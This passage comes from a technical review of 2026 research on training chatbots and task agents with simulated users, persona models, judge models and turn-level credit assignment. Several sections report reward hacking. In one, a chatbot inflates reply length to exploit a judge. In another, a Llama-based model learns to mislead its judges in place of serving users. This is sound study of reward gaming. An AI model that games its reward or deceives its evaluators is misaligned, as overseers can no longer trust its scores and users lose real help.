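For everyday chat, the developers used only the human-likeness reward. When the two rewards are added, a natural-sounding reply that misses the user's need can earn 1 point, the same as an empathetic reply that sounds like a machine. The developers avoided this kind of trade-off when training the judge.

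During this reinforcement learning, the chatbot receives a finished conversation history, writes one reply and gets its reward, without interacting with a simulated user. The developers call this "pseudo multi-turn" training and name live conversation with a simulated user as a future step. They used simulated users only to write some of the conversations for the chatbot's cold start and to test the finished model. Li and colleagues' survey is therefore wrong to list the work under reinforcement learning with simulated users.

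Scoring one reply at a time avoids having to divide credit between turns. But it leaves the user's next response out of training, so a question gets no credit for what the user's answer would reveal. CollabLLM simulated the next few turns for this reason.

### Numbers against verdicts

WorldPM was the most accurate of the trained judges, but it worked worst as a reward. Within a few training steps, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length while its reward kept rising. The preferred reply in each training pair had usually been the longer one, and WorldPM had apparently learned to favour length itself. This preference may also partly explain its 98% accuracy on pairs like those it was trained on.

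With the generative empathy judge, the reward rose steadily and the chatbot's replies did not become extremely long. That run also used the human-likeness judge, which might well reject essay-length replies in a chat. It is unclear whether the WorldPM run used that judge too, so the generative judge may not fully explain the difference between the two runs.

The developers then tried to make WorldPM more robust. When they used its raw score as the reward, hacking began after about 3,000 samples. Using its estimate of the probability that the reply beats a reference delayed hacking until about 4,000 samples. Rounding this probability to 0 or 1 also delayed hacking.

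These changes probably helped by limiting how much a reply could gain from being longer. A raw score can keep rising as the reply grows, but a probability can't exceed 1, and a rounded probability stops rising as soon as the reply wins. A losing reply can still win by getting longer, so some incentive to write longer replies remains.

### Do reasoned verdicts resist hacking?

The results in *Echo-N1* don't support the survey's general claim that combining 0-or-1 outputs with written reasoning helps a judge resist reward hacking. The human-likeness judge that saw only the reply had both features, and the chatbot still hacked it severely. The experiment with rounded rewards used WorldPM, which writes no reasoning, and the rounding only delayed the hacking. Showing the judge the conversation and supervising its reasoning may have mattered more.

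Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested reasoning judges more thoroughly. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to agree with it. They then trained other models on the smaller judges' scores and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

With judges that didn't reason, every trained model ended up reward hacking, with its score from the small judge approaching the maximum while its score from the large judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, scores from the large judge rose too, but when the researchers read the replies, they found that the best-scoring model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to mislead judges instead of doing what users asked. Its replies also fooled GPT-4.1 on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where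 the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The same thing happened when the judge compared pairs of replies and named the better one. A judge that reasoned was not always enough to produce even this apparent success. The small judges had first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning, and when Liu and colleagues skipped that step, the models being trained hacked the judges in the ordinary way.

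In the main experiment, scores from the large judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, presumably once the models found a trick that worked. A steady reward curve, like the one in *Echo-N1*, therefore can't rule out reward hacking later in training.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a judge's accuracy can be misleading. In its example, a user froze during a presentation, and the judge correctly prefers a comforting reply to a clinical one, but only because the comforting reply has a bulleted list. A chatbot trained on such judgments could learn to write lists instead of comforting people.

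Two judges chose the right reply in 74.1% and 74.7% of cases on one benchmark, but the reasoning behind these correct choices was unsound 40% of the time for one judge and 59% for the other. A model trained with the first judge improved, while one trained with the second collapsed. Across a handful of judges, the quality of the trained model had a correlation of only 0.37 with the judge's accuracy on that benchmark, but 0.95 with the share of cases in which both the verdict and the reasoning were right.

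Supervising the reasoning therefore seems to help more than asking for it. *Judging the Justification* (2026) supervises the reasoning without reference explanations, by training the judge to prefer the better of two justifications for the same correct verdict. This raised the share of verdicts that were right in both orders by up to 14.8 points. However, none of these methods has been shown to withstand a long training run like the one in which Llama learned to mislead its judges.

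### What the chatbot learned

Before reinforcement learning, the developers gave Qwen3-32B a cold start that made it worse at the intended job. On a test of emotional conversations, the resulting model won only 35.2% of comparisons with the original. On a test of memory, common sense and consistency, its score fell from 45.5% to 29.1%. The developers blame the mix of training examples, because only 4.45% were companion conversations and many more were role-play.

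After reinforcement learning, the finished chatbot won 79.9% of the emotional comparisons with the original model and 38.0% of those with Kimi K2. Its score on the memory test recovered only to 34.6%. The developers didn't train a version without the cold start, so it is unclear whether that step was worth the damage.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the emotional comparisons. It had also written the reference replies and much of the empathy judge's training data, so the chatbot may have learned Gemini's preferences as well as empathy.

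### Separating the actor from the scorer

The developers also built a test with live simulated users. They criticise SAGE, the simulator behind RLVER, for combining acting and scoring, and divide the work among three agents. An actor plays the user without knowing the scoring criteria. A director, who knows the whole story, decides when to reveal a memory or a change in the plot. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, looks for evidence that each reply helped or harmed the user, matches that evidence to written descriptions, and converts it into points using fixed rules.

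The separation isn't complete, because the director receives the running scores and can instruct the actor to become more defensive. But the actor can't reward a reply based on its own reaction to it.

The points describe a position in three dimensions: whether the user feels understood, feels emotionally supported, and feels able to act. The origin represents a user whose needs are met. Suppose a user starts at (−20, −25, −5). A reply that comforts them by 3 points but belittles their view by 1 moves them to (−21, −22, −5). A conversation succeeds if

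$$\big(\overline{\cos\theta} > \tau \ \text{ or } \ \lVert P_T\rVert < \epsilon\big) \ \text{ and } \ E > E_{\min}$$

where $\overline{\cos\theta}$ measures how consistently the replies pointed towards the origin, $\lVert P_T\rVert$ is the user's final distance from it, and $E$ is the total progress in the right direction. The last condition prevents a few well-aimed but weak replies from counting as success.

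The test has 30 cases, each lasting 12 to 45 turns. The original Qwen3-32B failed all of them. The text of *Echo-N1* reports 14 successes for the trained chatbot, but the paper's list of individual cases shows 17. The table gives two overall scores. One is a progress index that combines results, efficiency and stability. The other is a rating of the quality of the experience by a panel of four language models, including Gemini.

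| Model | Progress index | Panel rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.6 | 81.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.2 | 78.0 |
| Echo-N1 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| Doubao 1.5 Character | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 14.8 | 52.0 |

The chatbot improved greatly on the original model, and the improvement appeared in live conversations even though it was trained only on single replies. The survey reports that the chatbot beat much larger commercial character models, but the test included only one, Doubao 1.5 Character. The larger general-purpose models still scored higher. Gemini's first place means little, since it was also the judge and no people rated the conversations.

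Although the chatbot was trained to be empathetic, its scores on the separate dimensions show that it made progress mainly by analysing users' problems and encouraging them to act, while most conversations stayed on the negative side for emotional support. It was also slow to help, scoring only 34.6 for efficiency. Its training may explain this, because the judges compared single replies and did not assess whether a series of them left the user feeling better.

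## Users with lasting personas

A simulated customer's instructions often contain little beyond the task. In τ²-bench, one customer, Yusuf Hernandez, wants to exchange a fleece jacket for a red one with a half zip. He also wants to change his default address to one in Washington DC, which he won't reveal but which appears in one of his orders. The only description of his character is that he is shy and rigid.

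A persona gives a simulated user a history, a temperament, a writing style and motives that the user may never state. It should affect everything the user does, whereas UserVille's 20 preferences mostly concern how an agent asks its questions.

### How prompted personas go wrong

The simplest way to give a model a persona is to describe one in its prompt, but the model often drifts from the description. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that models contradict their earlier statements or stop behaving as the role requires. For example, a simulated patient might mention a fear of needles in the second turn and ask for an injection in the tenth.

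*SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking the simulated person about their concerns, emotions and motivation, first before the conversation and then at several points during it. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The drift at turn $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Drift}_t = d_{\cos}\big(\mathrm{emb}(r_t),\ \mathrm{emb}(r_0)\big)$$

where $r_0$ is the first answer, $r_t$ is the later one, and the distance $d_{\cos}$ is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. Some drift is legitimate, because a customer should feel better once the agent has solved their problem. Changes in motivation are more suspicious, since a person's goals seldom change within one conversation.

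Models also slip back into sounding like an assistant. In *UserLM-R1*, which presents a user model from Meituan, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o check replies to 220 manipulative messages for signs such as stilted politeness and excessive formality. Qwen3-8B scored 86.4 for robotic tone, apparently the percentage of replies with such signs. The score fell to 31.4 when the model reasoned before replying. *Thinking in Character*, however, warns that reasoning models can forget their role and think in a stiff, formal style. Both findings may be true, since one concerns the replies and the other the reasoning behind them.

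A subtler problem is that models can exaggerate a persona's traits. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the simulated user works in e-commerce and has an enthusiastic personality. A salesperson offers a 999-yuan product for 99 yuan, with two places left and a midnight deadline. Several models equated enthusiasm with impulsiveness and eagerly accepted, although someone in that job would probably find the offer suspicious. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning identified the sales tactics, but the model accepted anyway because 99 yuan was so little to lose.

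### Rewards for consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues used measures of persona drift as rewards. They checked whether each line fits the persona, whether it fits the earlier lines, and whether the simulated person answers questions about themselves consistently. After validating these measures against human annotations, they used multi-turn reinforcement learning to train the simulated users themselves, who played a patient, a student and a chat partner. Training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

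Such a reward discourages contradictions, but a consistent user isn't necessarily lifelike. For example, a simulated patient who answers every question with "I'm not sure" would rarely contradict their profile.

Other papers try to make simulators more versatile. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains one on literary characters, students' mistakes, social situations and ordinary users' messages. Stanford's *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators* recommends leaving out parts of the user's profile during training, because real profiles often have gaps.

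### The model's plan and the character's thoughts

To play a character well, a model has to consider things the character wouldn't, such as how to make a scene convincing. *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the model's planning from the character's inner monologue. The work comes from Fudan University and the Chinese company MiniMax.

In one example, the model plays Elizabeth Bennet, who unexpectedly meets Mr Darcy at Pemberley. The model first plans in the third person to stay polite and deflect with irony. It then writes Elizabeth's private thought, "Why does he look at me so?", followed by a raised eyebrow and a remark about the grounds. Formally, it samples a plan $s_t$ and then a reply $y_t$:

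$$s_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S, x_{\le t}), \qquad y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S, x_{\le t}, s_t)$$

where $S$ is the setting and $x_{\le t}$ is the conversation so far. The reply includes the character's thoughts, actions and speech. The plan stays hidden from both the reader and the judge, so the model can't earn a reward for an impressive plan that leads to a poor reply.

The training examples come from 760 books. Novels don't contain such plans, so a stronger model drafted them from the story so far and then rewrote them to fit what the character did next. It also expanded the characters' thoughts. One common error was mind-reading. For example, a character "knew" that someone intended to leave when all the character could have seen was that person glancing at the door.

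Supervised training with plans gave an average score of 50.9 on CoSER, a test of role-playing characters from books, compared with 48.6 for training without plans. The largest improvement, 3.2 points, was in fidelity to the character.

### A judge that chooses its own criteria

Echo-N1 trains separate judges for empathy and human-like speech. Du and colleagues instead trained one judge that decides which criteria matter in each scene. To prepare it, they had a language model write three to five principles for each of 300,000 pairs of replies, which gave 36,373 different principles. Clustering reduced these to 140, which experts merged and reworded into 51.

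A stronger model labelled the judge's training examples, using the 51 principles as a reference. The judge learned to write principles for the scene, compare the two replies on each one, and choose a winner or declare a tie. It learned first from supervised examples and then through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

Du and colleagues compared several forms of judging on 4,739 pairs labelled by human experts.

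| Form of judging | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Fixed principles, each reply scored separately | 60% |
| Principles written for the scene, each reply scored separately | 86% |
| Principles written for the scene, replies compared | 88% |
| The same, with written reasoning | 93% |

Choosing principles to suit the scene made by far the largest difference. But the 93% is probably too optimistic, because the finished judge was only 74.0% accurate on another test of 800 comparisons. Its training labels matched the experts' consensus only 80.5% of the time.

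The judge could also learn the shortcut of picking a winner and then rating that reply better on every principle. With unbalanced training data, the share of verdicts that gave each reply some credit fell from 18.0% to 6.2%. With a balanced mix of examples, the share stayed around 70%, and the judge was about four points more accurate.

During the role-player's training, the judge compared each new reply with one from a frozen copy of the supervised model. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. As in Echo-N1, the model wrote single replies to existing conversations and had no live partner.

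### HER trains the character

The table shows the results on CoSER and on MiniMax's own test, in which each conversation runs for 100 turns. The last column shows the part of MiniMax's test that penalises out-of-character behaviour.

| Model | CoSER | MiniMax test | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22.9 | 50.8 | 29.8 |
| HER, supervised only | 50.9 | 58.4 | 69.4 |
| HER, with reinforcement learning | 53.1 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
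| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.4 | 76.6 | 94.0 |

On CoSER, 28 of the 30 points gained came from supervised training. Reinforcement learning helped more over 100 turns, mainly in a category that covers repetition, contradictions and confused references. The score for staying in character did not improve.

In their survey, Li and colleagues group HER with UserRL under models that simulate users and dialogue. However, HER trains the model that plays the character. In a companion app, that character is the product, and the user is a real person. Du and colleagues did not train a task agent by having it talk to a HER character, so their results don't show whether doing so would help an agent serve people.

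Developers could use HER to build a simulated customer with its own motives. They would have to remove the inner monologue from each message before the agent read it, so that the agent couldn't read those motives directly. The scene-specific judge could also help check whether simulated customers behave plausibly.

### A customer who bargains

UserLM-R1 is designed for training task agents. Its simulated users receive calls from agents that try to sell them something, verify their details or interview them for a job. Zhang and colleagues wanted simulated users that would look after their own interests instead of giving in when first refused.

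Each user has a static profile that covers their background, personality, way of speaking and daily life. About 90,000 of these profiles started from preference data based on Reddit posts, and GPT-4o filled in the details. Each user also has a dynamic profile, which contains their memories relevant to the call, their main and minor concerns, and their current trust, emotion, patience and willingness to participate.

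Before each reply, UserLM-R1 infers the agent's goal, reviews the user's concerns, plans a response, updates the user's state and chooses a tone. In one example, the simulated user is a nurse who has just finished a night shift and gets a call from her union about benefits. The caller names the wrong hospital and says she has worked for 26 years instead of 25. UserLM-R1 corrected both mistakes, while Qwen3-32B corrected only the number of years.

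After supervised training, the user model learned through GRPO, with eight replies per example. A rule-based reward checks the format, the length of the reasoning and whether the reply contains the required profile fields. A second reward averages the scores for a set of criteria:

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} C_m(r, u)$$

where $r$ is the reasoning, $u$ is the reply and each $C_m$ scores one criterion. The criteria cover consistency with the profile, the quality of the reasoning, whether the reply follows from it, and how well the user recognises and counters manipulation.

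The next table shows the effect of each stage on the 8B model. The robotic tone and persona fidelity columns cover the 220 manipulative messages, and the last column covers 120 ordinary conversations.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Robotic tone (lower is better) | Persona fidelity | Ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.4 | 41.6 | 58.8 |
| With reasoning | 31.4 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| With reasoning about goals | 27.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
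| After supervised training | 19.5 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 69.7 | 65.8 |

Simply letting the model reason did most to remove the robotic tone. Training mattered more in ordinary conversations.

The 32B version scored 76.6 overall on the manipulative messages, compared with 60.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In ordinary conversations it only tied with DeepSeek-R1, and human evaluators preferred it in 44 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 48. Its advantage over DeepSeek-R1 is therefore in resisting manipulation, which its reward specifically encouraged.

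A simulated customer who resists manipulation isn't always realistic, because real people do fall for false deadlines and hidden fees. The resistance may still be useful in training, because the agent gets no reward for learning pressure tactics that never work.

### Searching for more human customers

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) search for better persona instructions without changing the user model's weights. Their method, Persona Policies, adds a paragraph to the simulated user's prompt that controls how the user communicates. The task, the facts available to the user and the test for success stay the same as in τ²-bench.

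A Python program generates the personas. It starts with four traits (terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous), and a language model repeatedly rewrites the program. Each version produces several personas for the same task, and each persona has a complete conversation with an agent.

To score these conversations, Chopra and colleagues reduce the user's side to 19 numbers, such as words per message, politeness, and how much identifying information comes in the first message. A classifier estimates the probability that these numbers come from a human conversation. A second score, coverage, checks that the personas together resemble the whole range of people:

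$$B = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_{H\to P} + d_{P\to H}}{2\,d_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{H\to P}$ is the average distance from each person to the nearest persona, $d_{P\to H}$ is the average distance from each persona to the nearest person, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the average distance between two people. If $d_{H\to P}$ and $d_{P\to H}$ are both 2 and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is 5, the coverage is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Ten copies of one convincing customer would score poorly because many people would have no persona near them.

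The search replaced general traits with concrete habits, such as sending a thought in several fragments or answering only the agent's last question. In retail, with Qwen3-Next as the user, coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.60, close to the 0.61 for a separate set of human conversations. Sixteen annotators reviewed 87 retail conversations, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 played the simulated users. They judged users with the new personas to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the standard simulator.

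These users look more human, but the classifier depends heavily on short messages and uneven message lengths. Among the personas for Yusuf, a frustrated retired teacher scored 0.975 and a meticulous legal clerk scored 0.25, even though some real customers write that way.

The personas are also less varied than their descriptions suggest. The legal clerk, a software engineer, a distracted parent and a data analyst are all described as sharing information readily, but their detailed instructions are to withhold some. The evolved program specifies "extreme contrasts" and that every user should forget or lose a piece of information, so it builds in some exaggeration.

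This may also affect the task. The retired teacher's instructions say to forget the half zip and to give a misspelt email address. If the teacher never mentions the half zip later, an agent could follow the teacher's requests correctly and still fail.

### What agents learn from these users

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two agents, one that negotiates sales and one that screens job candidates. They trained each agent once with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulated user and once with UserLM-R1. They report better results with UserLM-R1, especially for assertive customers on a budget and for cautious, demanding experts.

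This is direct evidence that a better simulated user can improve an agent. But the short account is unclear about whether real people took part in the final test. The experiment also compares two different user models, so the benefit may come from harder bargaining rather than more varied personas.

Chopra and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of user variety, although they used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained one version of Gemma 4 31B on successful conversations with standard users alone, and another on successful conversations with a mixture of standard users and the new personas, for the same number of steps. They then tested both versions on new tasks with four difficult simulated users (one sceptical, one incoherent, one impatient and one confused) from another research group.

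| Training of Gemma 4 31B | Retail, standard user | Retail, difficult users | Airline, difficult users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 18.1% | 36.3% |
| Standard users | 67.5% | 21.3% | 33.8% |
| Standard users and new personas | 75.0% | 25.0% | 41.3% |

(The paper gives 40.0% for the airline agent trained with standard users, but its four separate scores average 33.8%.)

Chopra and colleagues describe the retail result with difficult users as a 17% improvement, but the absolute gain is less than four percentage points. That is six more successes in 160 conversations if the agent tried each task once with each user. That difference could easily be due to chance. In a separate comparison that combined retail and airline tasks, the gain was 2.4 points, from 31.7% to 34.1%.

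Five of the six extra retail successes came with the confused user, who keeps questioning what was said earlier. Chopra and colleagues note that this behaviour is common among their new personas but rare in the standard simulator. The agent may therefore have learned to handle a particular difficulty it met in training. The new personas brought no improvement with the incoherent and impatient users in retail.

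The case that persona variety makes conversations look more human is therefore much stronger than the case that it makes agents better with unfamiliar users. A clearer test would be to train agents by reinforcement learning with the same user model, giving it one persona in some runs and many in others, and then compare how both groups of agents perform with real people. Chopra and colleagues leave testing with real users to future work.

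## Later methods for crediting individual turns

An agent booking a restaurant table may ask for the missing day in one turn and repeat a failed search in another. Bao and colleagues point out that GRPO gives both turns the same advantage if they belong to the same rollout. UserRL's simple turn-level rules did no better. SWEET-RL's critic could distinguish a good question from a wasted one, but it needed the reference solution. Four methods published in 2026 judge what a turn achieved in other ways.

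### Did the reply change the agent's next move?

InfoPO, which Kong and colleagues published in March 2026, rewards a turn if the reply to it changes what the agent does next. When a conversation is over, the program takes the agent's next message after that reply and calculates its probability twice, once with the reply in the context and once with the words "No information found." in its place. The reward for turn $t$ is

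$$r_t^{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\big]$$

where $h_t$ is the conversation up to the reply, $o_t$ is the reply, $\varnothing$ is the placeholder, and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens of the agent's next message.

Suppose the agent asks which airport the user wants to leave from, the user says Manchester, and the agent then writes a ten-token search for flights from Manchester. The token "Manchester" has a probability of 0.9 with the reply in the context and 0.01 without it. If the other nine tokens are equally likely either way, the question's credit is log(90)/10, or about 0.45. A question answered "Not really" probably gets credit close to 0, because the agent would have written much the same message without the reply.

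The question earns this reward even if the booking later fails. Tool results also count as replies, so a failed lookup that leads the agent to change its approach can earn some reward.

Kong and colleagues give the reward a basis in information theory. On average, they show, it equals the mutual information between the reply and the agent's next action. They also prove that an agent can't reliably identify one of $M$ equally likely goals unless its rewards over the conversation add up to at least

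$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta\log(M-1)$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure and $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that chance. With eight goals and no failures allowed, the minimum is log 8, or about 2.08, the equivalent of three perfectly informative yes-or-no answers.

The theorems describe an idealised version of the reward, which compares the real reply with an average over everything the user might have said. The software instead compares it with a fixed placeholder and divides by the length of the message, which the proofs don't do. The theorems also show only that information is necessary, not that it is sufficient, since a reply can change the agent's next message without bringing the agent closer to the goal.

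### When the information reward counts

InfoPO therefore adds the new signal to the ordinary GRPO advantage instead of replacing it:

$$A = A^{\text{task}} + \beta\, g\, A^{\text{info}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{\sigma/T}}$$

$A^{\text{info}}$ is the information reward normalised over all the turns in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the task rewards. The gate $g$ is 0.5 when every rollout in the group has the same task reward, and it falls as the rewards spread out, at a rate set by $T$.

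The method behaves differently across benchmarks because its settings differ. In UserRL's environments, the weight $\beta g$ is 0.25 for a silent group and still about 0.14 when two of five attempts succeed. On τ²-bench, it is 0.05 for a silent group and nearly zero otherwise, so the information reward matters there only when the task reward provides no learning signal. This was usually the case early in training, when 76% to 81% of τ²-bench groups were silent.

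The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user and no cold start. The UserRL scores weight its eight environments equally and, as before, aren't success rates. ColBench is the programming benchmark from SWEET-RL.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | UserRL's environments | ColBench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| UserRL's best setting | 0.53 | 34.2% | 11.3% |
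| InfoPO | 0.60 | 43.9% | 16.7% |
| InfoPO, no gate | 0.53 | 37.2% | 13.5% |
| InfoPO, no task reward | 0.40 | 28.5% | 10.1% |

When trained without the task reward, the agent did worse than an untrained model everywhere except in programming. The gain from full InfoPO was smallest on τ²-bench, which should have benefited most because it had the most groups in which the task reward gave no learning signal. Kong and colleagues had only 178 tasks to train on there, and the conversations often exceed 30 turns. An information reward lets the agent learn from a failed group, but it doesn't show the agent how to succeed at the task.

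An agent could game this reward by asking broad questions that draw long answers. Kong and colleagues found that among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 59% were questions about a specific missing detail, such as an order number, and 12% were generic questions like "Could you tell me more?" Without the gate, these shares were 32% and 31%, and the average conversation grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5.

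InfoPO needs no extra replies from the simulated user because it only rescores existing text, but training still took about 1.63 times as long on average. Another limitation is that its formula accounts for only the next message. If a customer explains early that a refund must go to a gift card, and the agent uses this fact six turns later, the question that prompted the explanation may receive very little credit.

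### Checklists and replayed users

*CM2*, from February 2026, is for tasks where no program can check the result. For each turn of an existing conversation between a user and a tool-using assistant, GPT-5 writes a list of yes-or-no questions about what the agent should do. In one example, the monthly payment for a van exceeds the customer's $500 target. The agent passes the question if its reply offers at least one way to lower the cost and doesn't go on to write a caption and hashtags.

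Each item points to its evidence in the original conversation and has a weight. It can also have prerequisites, so the agent gets no credit for it until it has satisfied certain other items. A smaller language model judges the items during training. The developers argue that such a model answers narrow questions more consistently than it assigns an overall score. The reward for a rollout is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{c} w_{t,c}\, s_{t,c}$$

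where $s_{t,c}$ is 1 if the agent satisfies item $c$ of turn $t$ after its prerequisites, $w_{t,c}$ is the item's weight, and $L$ is the number of turns in the rollout. The weights within a turn add up to 1. An agent that satisfies items worth 0.8 in one turn and 0.5 in the next gets 0.65.

The user in this training is a recording. After each turn, the program checks the items marked as strict. If the agent has satisfied them all, the program sends the next user message from the original conversation, and otherwise it ends the rollout. The strict items keep the recorded messages from becoming nonsensical, but an agent that asks a question of its own gets no answer to it. (The tools are more flexible. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, a language model invents the result.)

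The printed formula may also reward failing early, because it divides by the number of turns in that particular rollout. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first turn but ends the rollout there by failing a strict item would keep 0.8, more than an agent that continues and averages 0.7. This problem disappears if the software counts the missing turns as zeros.

Because the judge checks the list after every step, meaning a single tool call or message, the developers could compare assigning credit with one advantage for the whole rollout, one for each turn, or one for each step. In the step-level version, when a step satisfied an item, the earlier steps taken since the item's prerequisites were met also received credit, because they may have helped.

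The step-level version learned fastest at first, followed by the turn-level one. Then both collapsed, the step-level version sooner and more severely, while the rollout-level version kept improving. The developers attribute the collapses to errors by the judge and the simulated tools. These errors partly cancel out when the program adds up the scores for a whole conversation, but they affect learning directly when each step has its own advantage. The final version therefore uses detailed criteria but gives every turn in a rollout the same credit. The developers expect step-level credit to become workable with a more reliable judge than theirs, which activated only 3 billion parameters at a time.

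With a cold start, an 8-billion-parameter base model trained this way scored 26.8% on τ²-bench, compared with 18.4% after supervised training on the same conversations. On ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, the scores were 68.2 and 55.3. An existing 8B reasoning model still did better on τ²-bench, at 32.0%. Training that reasoning model instead, on 5,000 synthetic retail and airline conversations, raised its average to 41.4%. Its telecom score rose from 22.4% to 37.0%, although none of those conversations involved telecom. These comparisons show an advantage over imitation, but they don't show that a checklist works better than a pass-or-fail reward.

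Writing the checklists cost only about $0.10 per conversation. The reinforcement learning was expensive, taking 680 hours on 64 GPUs.

### Comparing turns that start from the same situation

STAGPO, an algorithm Bao and colleagues proposed in October 2026, compares a turn with what other rollouts did at the same point. This is harder in conversation than in a board game, where the same position often recurs. Two conversations with a free-text user almost never match word for word, so the agent itself has to describe the situation.

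Before every action, the agent writes a short note that the user doesn't see. The note records what the task needs from the user, what is still missing, and how the agent is trying to get it, including its last three tool calls and their outcomes. A program reduces this note to a key. On ToolWOZ, the key consists of the type of booking, the pending action, which details the agent already knows, and whether the last tool call worked. The key leaves out the values of those details, so requests for a table for two and a table for six can share a key.

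Turns with the same key form an anchor group if they come from at least three of the eight rollouts of a task. Each turn $t$ in rollout $i$ has a discounted return $G_{i,t}$, and the algorithm compares this with the anchor group's average $\bar G$:

$$G_{i,t} = \gamma^{\,T_i-t}R_i, \qquad A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{G_{i,t}-\bar G}{\sigma},\,-3,\,3\Big)$$

$R_i$ is the rollout's final reward, $T_i$ is its last turn, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards over all eight rollouts. Turns outside any anchor group keep their GRPO advantage.

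Bao and colleagues illustrate this with three rollouts that reach the same point in a restaurant booking. The agent knows the area, the type of food and the number of people, and its search has returned results, but it doesn't know the day. Four of the eight rollouts succeed overall, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the GRPO advantages are +1 and −1. If the two successful rollouts end three and five turns later, the calculation is as follows:

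| What the agent does | Result | Discounted return | Added advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day | Success 3 turns later | 0.857 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day | Success 5 turns later | 0.774 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
| Books without the day | Failure | 0 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

The average return is 0.544. GRPO would give every turn of the last rollout −1, whereas STAGPO distinguishes the premature booking from the other turns. Under STAGPO, an earlier turn in which that agent sensibly asked about the food keeps roughly −1, or gets its own comparison if enough other rollouts share its key.

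With a pass-or-fail reward, however, every turn of a failed rollout has a return of 0, so even an excellent question can't score above its anchor group's average. InfoPO can reward such a question. When all eight rollouts succeed, $\sigma$ is 0 but the discounted returns still differ, so the printed formula would push even tiny differences in speed to the limits of ±3 unless the software skips such groups.

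### A label that doesn't have to be right

Bao and colleagues arrived at this design after more direct ideas failed. They tried a bonus for asking about missing information, but it added to the signal from the task reward in only 2% to 7% of groups. Rewarding the agent for writing an accurate note lowered its success during training by 6.6 points, because the note's accuracy was unrelated to success within a group, so rewarding it only added noise.

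An inaccurate note can still work as a key. If the notes for three rollouts all wrongly list the day as known, the rollouts share a key, and the program can compare what the agent did next in each.

To test whether writing the note helps by itself, Qwen3.5-2B was trained on ToolWOZ with 40% of the user's sentences masked. From the same cold start, agents that wrote the note but received ordinary GRPO advantages succeeded 69.0% of the time with clear users, compared with 70.5% for agents that wrote no note and 84.1% for STAGPO agents. The improvement therefore comes from the comparison between turns.

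The cold start used only 33 of the model's own successful training dialogues, with no help from a stronger model. These examples contained no notes, but an instruction in the prompt was enough for the model to write complete notes in 79% of turns. After the cold start, the share of turns in anchor groups grew from 30% to 48% during training. Without the cold start, the share fell from 24% to 19%, apparently because different rollouts described the same situation differently. STAGPO also did worse than plain GRPO in that case.

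STAGPO needs no critic and no extra conversations, but the agent uses tokens to write a note before every action, and someone has to design the key for each domain. The key for τ²-bench retail, for example, includes whether the agent has verified the customer's identity.

### Coaching after the fact

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) uses feedback that real users rarely provide. Its simulated user, a model trained on human conversations, writes a private thought before each message. The training program uses these thoughts to coach the agent after the conversation.

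For example, a simulated user asks for a hotel, and the agent replies with a long list, then asks whether the location matters. The user thinks, "I only care about being near the station," but writes, "Not sure about these." A coaching model reads the whole conversation, including the user's thought, and writes a short note, such as "Find out what matters most to this user before listing hotels."

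The program now calculates the probability of each token in the agent's reply twice. A copy of the agent, the teacher, sees the note, while the agent itself sees only the public conversation. The weight of token $k$ is

$$g_k = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,[\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_k \mid H, \text{note}, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid H, y_{<k})]\big)$$

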